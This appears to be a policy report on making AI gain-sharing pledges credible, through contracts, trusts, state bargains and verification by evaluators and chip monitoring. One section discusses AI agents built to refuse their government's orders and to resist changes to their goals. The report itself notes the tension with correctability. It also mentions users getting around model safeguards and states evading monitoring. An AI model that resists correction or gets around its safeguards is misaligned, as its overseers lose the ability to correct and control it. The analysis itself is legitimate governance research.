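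The judge rejected Moderna's argument that its pledge could not cover companies already making vaccines. But he found that the pledge was "at most a temporary forbearance" and that Moderna had validly retracted any waiver by 7 March 2022, according to The Global Legal Post's *Partial win for Moderna in Covid-19 vaccine patent battle*. Contreras (2024), in *Moderna's U.K. Vaccine Patent Pledge Cut Short by Boilerplate*, blames the pledge's early end on its standard warning about forward-looking statements. The Court of Appeal upheld Moderna's patent in August 2025, according to Big Molecule Watch's *UK Court of Appeal Upholds Moderna mRNA Patent Against Pfizer/BioNTech* (2025).

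Moderna sought no damages for the first 17 months, so the pledge protected its competitors until Moderna decided the emergency was over. A company that wants rivals to rely on a pledge should therefore call it irrevocable and leave out the usual disclaimers. A rival that slows down because of a pledge would also have a better case than Pfizer and BioNTech had, particularly if it told the pledger so in writing at the time.

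The two sides also disagreed about when the pandemic ended. Moderna argued that it was over in the United Kingdom by July 2021, when vaccine supply exceeded demand. Pfizer and BioNTech argued for May 2023, when the World Health Organization's emergency committee advised that the international emergency was over. A pledge to pay "once we have built artificial general intelligence" would lead to a similar dispute about when that had happened, with far more money at stake. The Windfall Clause avoids this dispute by tying payments to profits.

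### Investors and firms that do not sign

An investor choosing between two equally promising AI firms will prefer the one that hasn't promised away part of its profits. A pledge could therefore shift investment to less scrupulous competitors and make them more likely to win.

O'Keefe and colleagues respond to this objection by suggesting that the firm pay the distributor in shares, or in bonds that convert into shares, instead of cash. The firm could then raise money by selling new preferred shares with a stronger claim on the windfall than the distributor's. But this protects new investors by shrinking the pledge. Suppose a firm with 100 shares signs the clause and later sells 300 more that are exempt from it. If all the shares earn equally, the clause now applies to only a quarter of the profits. AI companies raise so much outside money that this could easily happen before any windfall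 arrives. If the new shares are not exempt, their buyers bear part of the cost and the objection stands. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that the clause may not be worth pursuing if it can't avoid such incentives.

A more promising answer is to have the clause take effect only when every competitor has signed, as Bova, Müller and Harack suggested. The 2020 report contains no such condition. Firms could leave signed copies with a third party, which would release them all when the last one arrived. Investors then could not move their money to a competitor that hadn't signed, and no firm would give up profits while its rivals kept theirs.

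However, a single firm could block the scheme, and the firm most likely to win has the strongest reason to block it. Companies founded later would also be outside it. The drafters could require only the firms that control, say, 90% of the computing power used for advanced AI to join, but investors could still choose from a few unbound firms.

### Assets given up in advance

Under a contract, the winner holds the money until it is due. A company can instead give up something valuable during the race. It can place an asset in escrow, where a third party such as a bank holds it and hands it over when a stated event occurs. Or it can set up an irrevocable trust, in which trustees own the asset on behalf of named beneficiaries and the company can't take it back. The winner then has no payment to withhold, and would have to act to deprive the beneficiaries of their share.

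A company can commit to sharing its gains by putting some of its shares in a trust before it wins. Shares suit this better than cash because a company has the least cash before it wins, while its shares become more valuable if it succeeds. If a company worth $100 billion puts a tenth of its shares in a trust, the trust's stake is worth $10 billion. If the company wins the race and is then worth $10 trillion, the stake is worth $1 trillion, and nobody at the company has had to approve a payment.

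O'Keefe and colleagues suggest a variant in which a nonprofit receives bonds that turn into shares only if the firm makes windfall profits. They also sketch a trust for the equal benefit of everyone alive, possibly split among several countries so that no one government could seize all the money. A company that wanted its pledge to slow a race would name its rivals among the beneficiaries.

Companies have handed over shares before. Foundations control Carlsberg and Novo Nordisk, for example. Before going public in 2004, Google announced it would give its foundation about 1 percent of its equity and profits, and it did so the next year. A promise to hand over shares later is also easier to enforce than a promise of money. English courts regard some kinds of shares as unique, and *The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem* argues that this would make them more likely to order a company to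 deliver such shares than to award damages.

A company that can't take back the trust's shares can still make them worth less. If it doubles the number of shares and gives the trust none of the new ones, the trust's tenth becomes a twentieth. It could also withhold dividends or move its best technology to a sister company. The company's charter would have to let the trustees block such moves, and the company would have to have no power to appoint or dismiss them. The beneficiaries could sue trustees who neglected their duties.

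This arrangement appeals to a rival mainly because the rival can check most of it before slowing down. The rival can read the trust deed and the charter, and confirm that the trust owns the shares.

### Shares held by rivals or open to anyone

A company can also let its rival become a part-owner directly. This need not be a gift. In the contest for a prize of 100, suppose that A sells B the right to a fifth of the prize if A wins. At even odds this right is worth 10, so B pays 10 for it. B now receives 20 if A wins, and its stake falls from 100 to 80, just as it would with a fully believed pledge. A's stake also falls to 80. The payoffs are as follows:

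| | Each side spends on the race | A's payoff | B's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| No deal | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| A gives B the right to a fifth | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| B buys that right for 10 | 20 | 30 | 30 |

Any price between 5 and 15 leaves both sides better off than no deal, because they waste less on the race. So A has a selfish reason to sell, even though it would lose by making the gift. Swapping shares works too. If each side gives the other a fifth, both end up with 35, the same as if they had made pledges that both believed.

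Ownership also helps with the timing problem. If A wins, B's shares in A rise in value whether or not A chooses to share its gains, and B may be able to sell them before A pays any dividend. Like a trust, B would need protection against new share issues and transfers of technology. But as a shareholder, it could go to court itself if A's directors breached their duties.

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, the philosopher Bostrom (2025) proposes much wider ownership. One or more corporations would develop artificial general intelligence within rules set by a government, with stronger corporate governance and safeguards against expropriation. Foreign governments and individuals anywhere could buy shares. According to *Open Global Investment comparisons and critique*, Bostrom argues that this would be robust because it relies on property norms that have already worked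 in practice. He describes the model as basically the status quo and is not strongly committed to it, but wants it worked out so that people can compare it with alternatives such as a new Manhattan Project.

Whether open investment would slow a race depends on who buys the shares. If savers around the world own part of A but B and its owners do not, B still has as much to gain from winning. A rival laboratory may prefer to spend its money on chips than on A's shares. A foreign government with a large holding would have less to lose from A winning, provided it trusted A's home government not to confiscate the shares. Open investment also distributes the gains according to what people can afford to invest, so it would do little for the poor.

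### Antitrust law

Competition law is an obstacle to any arrangement that pays rivals to compete less. In the United States, the Clayton Act bars a company from buying any part of another's stock if the effect may be to substantially lessen competition. If A and B bought stakes in each other to slow their race, lessening competition would be the purpose of the deal. O'Keefe and colleagues warn that even an independent fund could attract scrutiny if it actively managed large stakes in several competing AI firms.

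If the leaders of several AI companies publicly supported a slowdown, customers might sue, alleging an illegal agreement among competitors. A signed contract to share profits and slow development would give those customers far stronger evidence than public statements would.

An agreement to give money to the public is probably legally safer than an agreement to pay rivals. O'Keefe and colleagues note that the US Federal Trade Commission has accepted that companies can work together on social responsibility without harming competition. But a donation to outsiders usually does less to slow a rival than a payment to that rival, so a designer may have to give up some effectiveness for legal safety.

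A company could act alone and promise its rivals a share of its gains without asking for anything in return. This would make it harder to accuse the company of conspiracy, but a court might be less willing to enforce the promise. The company could avoid the enforcement problem by irrevocably placing stock in a trust for its rivals, because it would already have made the gift. The trust could still weaken competition, so the company would be wise to seek the competition authorities' approval before setting it up.

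## Designing a bargain between states that neither side wants to break

A company that breaks a promise to share its gains may have to answer to a court, but states have no comparable authority above them. The International Court of Justice hears a case only if the states involved accept its jurisdiction, and it relies on the UN Security Council to enforce its judgments. The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, can each veto enforcement, so a bargain between them will last only while each does better by keeping it than by breaking it.

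### Why a rising state cannot bind its later self

In 1995 James Fearon asked why states fight when war is costly and a settlement could leave both sides better off. One of his answers was the commitment problem, which arises when a state that is about to grow stronger cannot bind itself not to use that strength later. In 2006 Robert Powell showed that a large, rapid shift in power can lead to war even when each side knows everything about the other.

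Suppose two evenly matched states divide an income of 100 a year. A war would destroy a fifth of the income and give the winner the rest, so each state expects 40 a year from fighting now. Next year, one will gain an AI advantage that cuts the other's chance of winning a war from a half to one in twenty. The weaker state could then expect only 4 a year from fighting, so the stronger one would have no reason to offer it more.

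Even if the stronger state handed over all 100 this year, the weaker state would receive only 136 over ten years, compared with 400 from fighting at once. Both would prefer a permanent split of 55 and 45 to fighting, but nothing would force the stronger state to honor it next year. A laggard that agrees to hold back in an AI race faces the same danger, because its restraint helps the leader's advantage grow.

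Making a sacrifice in advance is a poor way for a state to show that its pledge is sincere here, though it might work in other settings. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) consider how the United States could assure its adversaries that it would not use a decisive advantage to threaten their survival. They argue that such a sacrifice would prove little, because an aggressive government would make it too. That government has even more to gain than a restrained one from keeping its rivals calm until it has won.

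A public promise is also weak evidence that a government will share its gains, because voters may not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary. Even a sincere government may lose office before the promise has to be kept, or may want different things once it has so much power.

### What states are racing for

A state may race because it wants the gains from AI or because it fears what a rival would do with them. Suppose winning is worth 1 to a state and losing is worth −4, because the winner could dictate terms to it. Its stake in the race is the difference, 5. If the rival promised to hand over its whole prize of 1 after winning, losing would be worth −3, and the stake would fall only to 4. Benefit sharing alone can do little to weaken such a state's reason to race.

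Power sharing addresses the fear more directly, because a veto over deployment, or a copy of a leading model that the leader can't take back, gives the recipient some way to protect itself. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) reports that good outcomes in simulations of the race often required agreements that protected the autonomy and values of ideologically opposed states. But such agreements are hard to trust. If China promised to let Western states build their own transformative systems after it had built one, they would need very strong evidence that it would keep its word.

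In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) distinguish two kinds of assurance. A sovereignty guarantee lets the leader pull ahead but rules out particular threats, such as technology that would disable other states' nuclear deterrents. A balance-of-power guarantee stops any state from getting far ahead, for example by capping computing power or sharing leading models.

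Leaders would much rather give a sovereignty guarantee, because they could keep most of the gains. Laggards have good reason to refuse one, because an unforeseen threat might appear years later, when they are too weak to renegotiate. They may do better to demand a balance of power early, while they still have military and economic leverage.

### A bargain over older technology

Stafford and Trager propose a bargain that could hold without a court to enforce it. Their model, in a preliminary draft from 2022, has two states that each choose in every period whether to do research. Research costs 1 per period, may produce a discovery, and may cause an accident that hurts both states. Any discovery beyond what either state already knows might turn out to be transformative AI, but nobody can tell in advance which one will. Transformative AI ends the race. The winner then receives a benefit in every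 later period, and the loser suffers a loss.

Ordinary discoveries are valuable too. The leader receives the whole benefit of a discovery that only it has, but the two states split the benefit equally if both have the discovery. At the end of each period, the leader can give the laggard some of its knowledge.

Under the bargain, the laggard does no research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard an older one, so the gap between them stays the same. The laggard gets tested technology without paying for research, and the leader no longer has to worry about being overtaken or about accidents in the laggard's laboratories. If the leader withholds a discovery or the laggard starts research, the bargain ends and both states race.

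Stafford and Trager work through a case with these parameters:

- A state that does research has a 40 percent chance of a discovery in each period.
- Each discovery at the frontier has a 10 percent chance of being transformative.
- An ordinary discovery yields 0.9 per period.
- Each state's research causes expected accident damage of 0.25 per period to both states.
- Winning is worth 1 per period, and losing costs 4.
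- Each state values the next period at 95 percent of the present one.

They find that both states keep the bargain only if the leader is exactly two discoveries ahead. The model's formulas also give the size of each side's incentive, measured in units of one period's research cost:

| Leader's lead | Leader's gain from keeping the bargain | Laggard's gain from keeping the bargain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 discovery | 3.3 | −4.1 |
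| 2 discoveries | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| 3 discoveries | −0.5 | 5.8 |

A laggard that is only one discovery behind has too good a chance of overtaking the leader to give up. The leader is more tempted to break the bargain as its lead grows. If it withholds one discovery, it keeps an extra 0.45 in every later period, worth 9 in total. But it also restarts the race, which reduces its payoff by 12.3 if it is one discovery ahead, 9.8 if two ahead and 8.5 if three ahead. Withholding therefore benefits the leader at a lead of three, because the laggard is no longer enough of a threat to be worth placating.

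The leader faces this problem because ordinary discoveries are so valuable in the example. Even a laggard with no hope of winning gains about 3.4 from a period of research that costs it 1.25, including accidents, so it will never drop out on its own. A distant laggard would give up even without a deal if discoveries were worth much less, while no gap between the two states would produce a bargain if discoveries were worth much more.

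Higher stakes can make cooperation easier. When Stafford and Trager reduce the penalty for losing from 4 to 1, the laggard accepts the bargain whatever the gap between the two states, but the leader always refuses it because it has less to fear from losing.

A security guarantee could widen the range in which the bargain works. Suppose the leader could credibly promise that, after its victory, a laggard that had kept the bargain would lose only 3.5 per period instead of 4. By the same formulas, even a laggard one discovery behind would then hold back.

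### When cash fails and technology works

A laggard may refuse regular cash payments because the gap grows while it holds back and the leader can eventually stop paying. In some versions of the model, the laggard plans to resume racing just before that point, so the leader plans to stop paying earlier still. The same reasoning applies to each earlier payment, back to the first, so the two states never make the deal. A single large payment at the start also fails, because the laggard could take the money and race anyway.

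Sharing technology instead of cash avoids this problem because it keeps the gap between leader and laggard constant. The laggard can still threaten to resume racing, so the leader still has a reason to share. This advantage is greatest when ordinary discoveries come quickly and transformative AI is probably a long way off.

Cash can still work, for example when discoveries come slowly and the payments may last long enough for the laggard to accept them even though they will eventually stop. For some parameters, only cash works. In the numerical example, the formulas imply that a payment of 3 per period would sustain the bargain at any gap of three discoveries or more, where technology sharing fails. Research is so valuable there that the laggard would always resume it if the payments stopped. A designer choosing between cash and technology should therefore ask whether the laggard could and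 would still return to the race in five or ten years.

Giving a laggard online access to the leader's systems has much the same weakness as cash, because the leader can switch the access off and the laggard may learn little about building its own systems. Dennis and colleagues warn that powerful states could also use benefit sharing to pressure weaker ones into policies they would otherwise reject.

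The model probably makes it too easy for a laggard to resume research, since a state can stop for years and then restart at full speed. In practice, its researchers would find other work and its chips would become outdated. A real bargain would have to let the laggard keep a trained workforce and modern computing power, although both would make cheating easier.

### Hidden cheating and the last discovery

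Stafford and Trager also consider what happens if the leader can't see whether the laggard is doing research. A cheating laggard keeps receiving technology while it tries to overtake the leader, but it can't openly use its secret discoveries, and an accident would reveal the cheating. For some parameters, the laggard does better by cheating, so the leader refuses the deal. The bargain still holds if transformative AI is likely to take a long time, or if accidents are common or harmful enough.

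In another version, the laggard can't see whether the leader has made a discovery, so the leader shares discoveries on a fixed schedule. This can also work, but bad luck can end it. If the leader goes a long time without a discovery, it may have nothing left to share, and the laggard can't tell this from cheating. These results show that a bargain can survive when one side can't monitor the other. Stafford and Trager did not test a case in which neither side can monitor the other, which is closer to the position of two secretive governments.

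States would also have to agree on how large the gap between them is. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) uses two measures. Calendar lag is how long ago the leader was where the laggard is now, and catch-up time is how long the leader could stop work and still be ahead. Catch-up time is the better guide for this bargain because it shows how serious a threat the laggard would be if it resumed racing. A laggard that can copy published methods might be a year behind by the calendar but need much less than a year to catch up.

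The bargain doesn't cover the main prize, the transformative discovery. When the leader makes that discovery, it doesn't have to share it, and the game ends. The laggard keeps the older technology it has received but suffers the full harm of losing. In the numerical example with a gap of two, the laggard expects to be 2.4 worse off under the bargain than if both sides stopped research for good. It accepts because racing would leave it 4.7 worse off.

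The bargain also weakens as transformative AI gets closer. If each discovery had a 20 percent chance of being transformative instead of 10 percent, a laggard two discoveries behind would go back to racing. If both states knew the next discovery would be the last, the laggard would have no further transfers to wait for. A bargain that works for years could therefore fail when the race becomes most dangerous.

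### How sharing can speed up a race

Sharing technology can make a race more dangerous if it narrows the gap between the competitors. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that choose when to deploy a risky technology and whether to use a safer version or a more powerful one. If the states are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is weak, the laggard doesn't deploy the risky technology unless it catches up, so helping it catch up increases the danger to both.

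If hostility is high and the laggard is fairly capable, however, the danger falls if the laggard draws level. While it is behind, it is willing to gamble on an unsafe system because it can't win any other way. Stafford and colleagues compare the laggard to a runner who is just far enough behind to be tempted to cut corners. Sharing technology may therefore be safer with a desperate rival than with a relaxed one, provided it brings the rival all the way to parity.

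Even sharing safety research can backfire in this model. A small improvement in safety may persuade a state to deploy more powerful AI that it had considered too dangerous. Larger improvements do reduce the overall risk.

A leader could tell that sharing was narrowing the gap if the laggard's catch-up time fell after each transfer. Sharing would be making the race more dangerous if the laggard then deployed systems it had held back, or if the leader began to shorten its own safety tests.

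A state might also start an AI programme so that others will pay it to stop. In the numerical example, the leader shares technology with a laggard two discoveries behind but not with one that is three behind, so the state further behind has a reason to narrow the gap. A cluster of new programmes shortly before negotiations would be a warning sign, especially if they had large announced budgets but few researchers or chips. Negotiators could base payments on each state's capabilities at a date before the talks were announced. They could also pay states that never started a programme as much as those that agree to stop.

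An offer to share the gains from AI can also make the race more attractive. If a government offers hundreds of billions of dollars for restraint, others may conclude that AI is worth far more than they had thought. Patell and Guest see a similar risk in some of their own proposals. For example, tighter Pentagon oversight of secret weapons developed with AI might reassure other states, but it might also suggest that such weapons were close. If an offer had this effect, AI spending would rise soon afterward, before any money or technology had changed hands, perhaps even in states that had received no offer.

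### Phased steps and deposits

Dividing a bargain into small steps makes it less tempting to break. If the leading state shares its technology in a hundred instalments, it gains only a little by withholding one and loses the benefits of the later steps. Reversible steps also help, because a lagging state that pauses its programme without dismantling it can restart if the leader stops sharing.

Fudenberg and Koh find that rivals can sometimes restrain themselves in this reversible way without any payment. In their model, the leader races until its systems are a certain distance ahead of what safety research can handle. It then pauses until either safety research or the follower, which races throughout, catches up. They designed the model for firms but think the results might also apply to the United States and China.

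Phasing a bargain works only if the steps come faster than the balance of power changes. If AI systems began to improve themselves rapidly, the leader could move from a modest advantage to a decisive one between two steps.

The leader could also place valuable assets in escrow and forfeit them if it broke the bargain. A modest deposit might be enough during the race. In the numerical example, a leader three discoveries ahead gains only 0.5 by breaking the bargain, so it would keep sharing if its deposit were worth more than that. A deposit of about 2.3 would be enough at any gap, as long as the leader could keep using the asset while it was in escrow.

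Holding a leader to its word after it has won is much harder. Patell and Guest identify three difficulties:

- If the deposit is returned on a fixed date, an aggressive state can wait for that date and then break its promise. They suggest depositing AI chips in a country outside the leader's control. The leader could use the chips remotely for as long as it behaved, and the host could seize or destroy them if it didn't.
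- A deposit that seems enormous today might be trivial to a state that AI had made vastly richer. The deposit could grow with the economy, or consist of things that AI can't make more plentiful, such as prized historical artefacts.
- The leader might take the deposit back by force. The host could threaten to destroy it at the first sign of an attack, so the leader would have to strike the host and its rival at the same time.

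### Joint control

States could instead stop any one of them from gaining a decisive advantage. Aarne and Petrie discuss AI chips with a tamper-resistant processor that could prove how someone had used the chip, or refuse forbidden tasks. With such chips, a leading state could give its rivals copies of its best models that they could run in private and that it could not later withdraw. Each bloc could also have the power to disable much of the others' AI hardware, which would give blocs that had fallen behind leverage to demand a slower pace or a share of the technology. The most ambitious option is a single international project for all frontier AI development.

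Aarne and Petrie give a simple test of whether two equal powers would keep such an agreement. Let cooperation be worth 1 to each state, and losing the race or suffering a disaster be worth 0. If W is the value of winning, d is the chance that a race ends in disaster and p is the chance that the first state to break the agreement wins, that state gains only if

W × (1 − d) × p > 1

A state's willingness to break the agreement depends heavily on how much more it values dominance than an equal share. If the chance of disaster is 10 percent and winning is worth 1.5 times an equal share, a state would need a better than 74 percent chance of winning to break the agreement. If winning is worth twice an equal share, a 56 percent chance is enough.

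This test also shows how a gain-sharing pledge could do harm. If the loser of a renewed race would still receive 0.5, the threshold in the first example falls from 74 to 61 percent, because breaking the agreement is less risky. States should therefore share gains only with those that keep the agreement.

Aarne and Petrie think that agreements based on verification would probably be more stable than ones that the chips themselves enforce. With verification, a state that catches its rival cheating can respond at once, so the rival gains little by cheating. If the chips enforce the rules and one state secretly finds a way around them, its rivals could remain bound while it raced ahead. The cheating state might even be able to block an update that would release them.

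### AI systems that carry out agreements

A state could also use AI systems that would refuse to break its promise. *Treaty-Following AI* (Maas and Olasunkanmi, 2025) proposes that governments use AI agents that follow instructions unless doing so would violate a particular treaty. The paper suggests that the leading state's commitment to share benefits could become nearly irrevocable if such agents did much of its work.

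For this to work, the treaty would have to put the agents in charge of making the payments, and the government would have to be unable to replace them with people or ordinary software. Refusing illegal orders would not be enough, because a government can break a promise to pay simply by not paying.

The technology is also unproven. *Mind The Gap* (2026) points out that the proposal assumes agents can reflect on legal questions and decide to refuse an order. Patell and Guest note that users still find ways to make AI systems do things their developers meant to prevent, and that anyone with a model's parameters can cheaply undo its training to refuse.

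A laggard would need to be sure that every powerful system it knew of would obey the treaty, and that the leader had no secret systems. The treaty-following agents would also have to refuse to help build successors that ignored the treaty. Even if all this were possible, a mistake in the treaty might be very hard to correct. For safety reasons, developers usually want to be able to change an AI system's goals, and this arrangement would deliberately make that difficult.

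Rivals could jointly develop AI to enforce their bargain. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios* notes that theories of international relations often explain conflict by the lack of reliable ways for states to commit to peace. AI that could provide such a way would be useful far beyond sharing gains. But states may need a bargain before they have AI they can trust to enforce it.

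### The sceptics' case

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models states that race to deploy artificial general intelligence even though each expects to lose from it, because letting a rival go first would be worse. On this account, a voluntary pause would probably fail because it leaves those incentives unchanged. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) adds that no world authority can enforce an agreement, that states can train and copy AI models in secret, and that a state gains most by cheating when others hold back.

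The argument applies even more strongly to promises to share. Every self-enforcing bargain depends on the laggard's ability to punish the leader, and a decisive advantage by definition removes that ability. To make its promise credible, the leader would have to give the laggard real power before winning, through a veto, equal technology or control of the leader's chips. The laggard has little reason to believe a promise backed by anything less, but a leader that expects to win has little incentive to give up that much. The bargain over older technology postpones this problem, but it works only when the gap between the two states is within a narrow range, and rapid progress could push them outside that range before negotiations begin.

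This reasoning is hard to answer if both sides are sure that one of them will soon gain a decisive advantage, but Patell and Guest stress that the two sides may not be sure. Such an advantage may be impossible against a state with nuclear weapons, or it may last only until others catch up. A lagging state that believes either doesn't need a permanent guarantee. It may hold back if it is confident enough that it will be safe for the next few years.

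A leader that isn't sure of winning also has a reason to give up some power. In Aarne and Petrie's test, a state with an 80 percent chance of winning would prefer an equal agreement if winning were worth 1.5 times as much as the agreement and the chance of disaster were above about 17 percent. The state that is behind could make the agreement more attractive by offering concessions. Both sides therefore have the most reason to negotiate while the outcome of the race is uncertain.

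## Checking that gains are declared, shared and matched by restraint

The parties to a gain-sharing pledge may need evidence that gains are declared, shared and matched by restraint, and different people would have to collect each kind of evidence. A rival that agrees to hold back in return for a share will usually want proof that the pledger is holding back too.

| What has to be checked | Useful evidence | Who could collect it |
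|---|---|---|
| The pledger has made a gain | Company accounts, tax returns, internal tests of new models | Auditors, tax authorities, evaluators inside the company |
| The promised part has arrived | Bank receipts, share registers, tests of any model provided | The recipient or its trustees |
| The other side is holding back | Chip inventories, training records, staff interviews | Evaluators, inspectors, intelligence agencies |

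Stafford and Trager's model showed that some bargains can hold even when monitoring is imperfect. But a rival with no way to check a pledge will trust it less.

### Gains that never appear as profit

A company has a lot of freedom over how much profit it reports. Suppose a developer makes a profit of 100 from AI and has promised to share a fifth of it, so it owes 20. It could license its model cheaply to another company with the same owners, which sells access to the public and books 70 of the profit. The developer would report 30 and owe 6. Multinational companies use similar internal prices to move profits to low-tax countries.

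The developer could also defer its profit. If it spends 60 on researchers and rented computing power for its next model, it reports 40 and owes 8. It may owe more later, but if it reinvests like this every year, the recipient gets little until the race is over. Moving and deferring profits can be legal, unlike hiding sales or inventing costs, which is fraud that auditors and tax authorities already look for.

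A contract can deal with the first problem by covering every company under the same control, so that the prices they charge each other cancel out. Deferring profits is harder to prevent because a growing company has legitimate reasons to reinvest them. This can delay payments under the Windfall Clause, which depend on annual profits. Shares are less affected because their price should rise if investors expect the reinvestment to pay off.

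The most important gain in a race might never be sold. A developer that uses its best model only to build a better one earns no revenue from it and has to pay for the chips. Its accounts therefore show a cost, even though its lead, which may be what its rivals fear most, has grown.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, tried to measure a gain of this kind in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had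 between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration.

A rival can use an estimate like this to tell that a gain has occurred, but it is too uncertain to determine how much a company owes. If a pledge required payment in proportion to the increase in speed, a company would owe almost seven times as much at 3 times the old rate as at 1.3 times. It would be easier to promise recipients access to each new model within, say, six months of when the company first uses it internally, because an evaluator would then mainly have to record a date.

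### Delivery that the recipient can see

The forms of payment differ in how easily a recipient can confirm delivery and how easily the pledger can reverse it:

| What the pledger promises | Can the recipient see it arrive? | Can the pledger take it back? |
|---|---|---|
| Cash | Yes | Not without a lawsuit or force |
| Shares | Yes, in the share register | Not directly, but it may be able to dilute them |
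| A copy of a model | Yes, but the pledger may have kept a better one | No |
| Online access to a model | Only partly | Yes, at any time |
| Protection in a crisis | Not until the crisis comes | Yes |

Someone with online access to a model sees its answers but not the system that produced them, so whoever promised the access could quietly slow the service down or substitute a weaker model. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes promising access to a particular model from promising access to a state's best model. For the first promise, the recipient has to confirm that the answers really come from that model. For the second, the recipient also has to confirm that the state's other models, including any it keeps secret, are all worse. The drafters of an agreement can avoid that much larger task by naming the model or by specifying how well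 it must do on agreed tests.

A recipient can see some preparations for its protection, such as troops stationed on its territory, but these preparations don't prove that the protector would use them.

### Evaluators inside AI companies

Outsiders can't easily tell whether a company is holding back, because it can release fewer products while racing in private. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the worst risks may arise while a company uses a model internally, often long before release. Tests of finished models would miss much of that risk.

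In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) describes embedded evaluators who check that a company is keeping its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its models and how it trains them. The precedent is banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff.

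Anthropic named Accenture, a large consulting company, as its first evaluator. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. It also acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, points out that Anthropic will pay for the work and that Accenture is already the largest user of its programming tool, Claude Code. Anthropic said that pooled or government funding would be better, but that neither exists.

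On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had started giving a team from METR similar access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially. METR fits that description better than Accenture. According to Bot Mutiny, METR accepted no payment for its assessment, only free use of Anthropic's models.

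*Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reported that Anthropic could not veto the METR team's conclusions but could remove non-public information from what METR published. In the November assessment, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, although METR was free to disclose the removal.

Rivals have more reason to trust an evaluator that publicly disagrees with the company it evaluates, and METR has used its freedom to do so. Anthropic had set a threshold meant to give early warning of risks from AI that automates research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepted that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed this threshold.

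These evaluators are there to check safety, and nobody has asked them to check a gain-sharing pledge. With a wider brief, they could also confirm how much computing power a company devotes to new models and when it starts using each one. But a company that admits evaluators voluntarily can also send them away. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes making embedded evaluators part of AI safety legislation. A law that required companies to admit evaluators would remove that option.

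### Checking restraint between states

Two rival governments would first have to turn "holding back" into something measurable, such as a limit on the computing power used to train any one model. Baker and colleagues then divide the task into four checks:

- The declared work on AI took place as described.
- That work complied with the rules.
- No declared data centre did other, undeclared work.
- Neither state has a hidden data centre.

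States could carry out these checks in six largely independent ways. Three rely on technology: security features built into AI chips, devices that intercept the data passing between chips, and sensors that record signs of activity such as power use. The other three rely on whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence agencies. States could start using these three fairly soon, but nobody knows how well they would work against a determined government. The technical methods need much more research and testing, and until then states could probably get around them.

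Some of that research has since appeared. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to record the data going into and out of a group of AI chips, even if the two sides have no processor they both trust. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates on-site inspection as usable today, but too labour-intensive for continuous monitoring. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to check limits on AI research itself. Such limits may matter more over time, because better algorithms let a state do more with fewer chips.

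Hidden data centres are probably the weakest point in these checks. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, expect states to be able to monitor declared chips and track new ones, since only a few companies can make them. Finding chips that already exist is harder. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them, but located the data centres of only 15 percent. It looked only for large sites, so a determined search would find more.

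Satellites reliably detect data centres that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 powerful chips, but may miss smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that hundreds of thousands to millions of chips have no known owner. Half a million chips would fill 50 sites of about 10,000 each. Satellites would be of little help if a future agreement required detecting projects that use only a few hundred chips.

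Diplomacy is further behind than the research. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026). Two months later their presidents agreed that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI, but neither side had explained how this would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) explores how the two countries could check each other's commitments and concludes that practical arrangements still need research, testing and the involvement of both governments.

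### The conflict between openness and secrecy

Evidence that would reassure a rival can also help it win. Training records that prove a company is holding back may reveal how it trains its models, and a visit to a military laboratory may show an enemy what to attack. Anthropic gave this kind of reason for its redactions, saying they removed information "that could accelerate other AI developers". When a committee of the British House of Commons asked for the full report, White (2026) declined on Anthropic's behalf, accepting that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

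A sincere pledger may therefore refuse an inspection for the same reason as a pretender. In the earlier contest for a prize of 100, a sincere pledger gained 2.3 from winning the complete trust of an undecided rival. If an inspection would leak secrets worth more than that, even a sincere pledger would prefer to refuse it and leave its rival in doubt.

To reduce this drawback, each side can reveal only what the other needs. Baker and colleagues note that the location of a data centre is less sensitive than what happens inside it, and that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were. For more sensitive information, they suggest running agreed tests inside a secure computer that releases only a short result, such as "pass" or "fail". The UK's AI Security Institute has tried this kind of technology with Anthropic, but current versions can probably be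 hacked.

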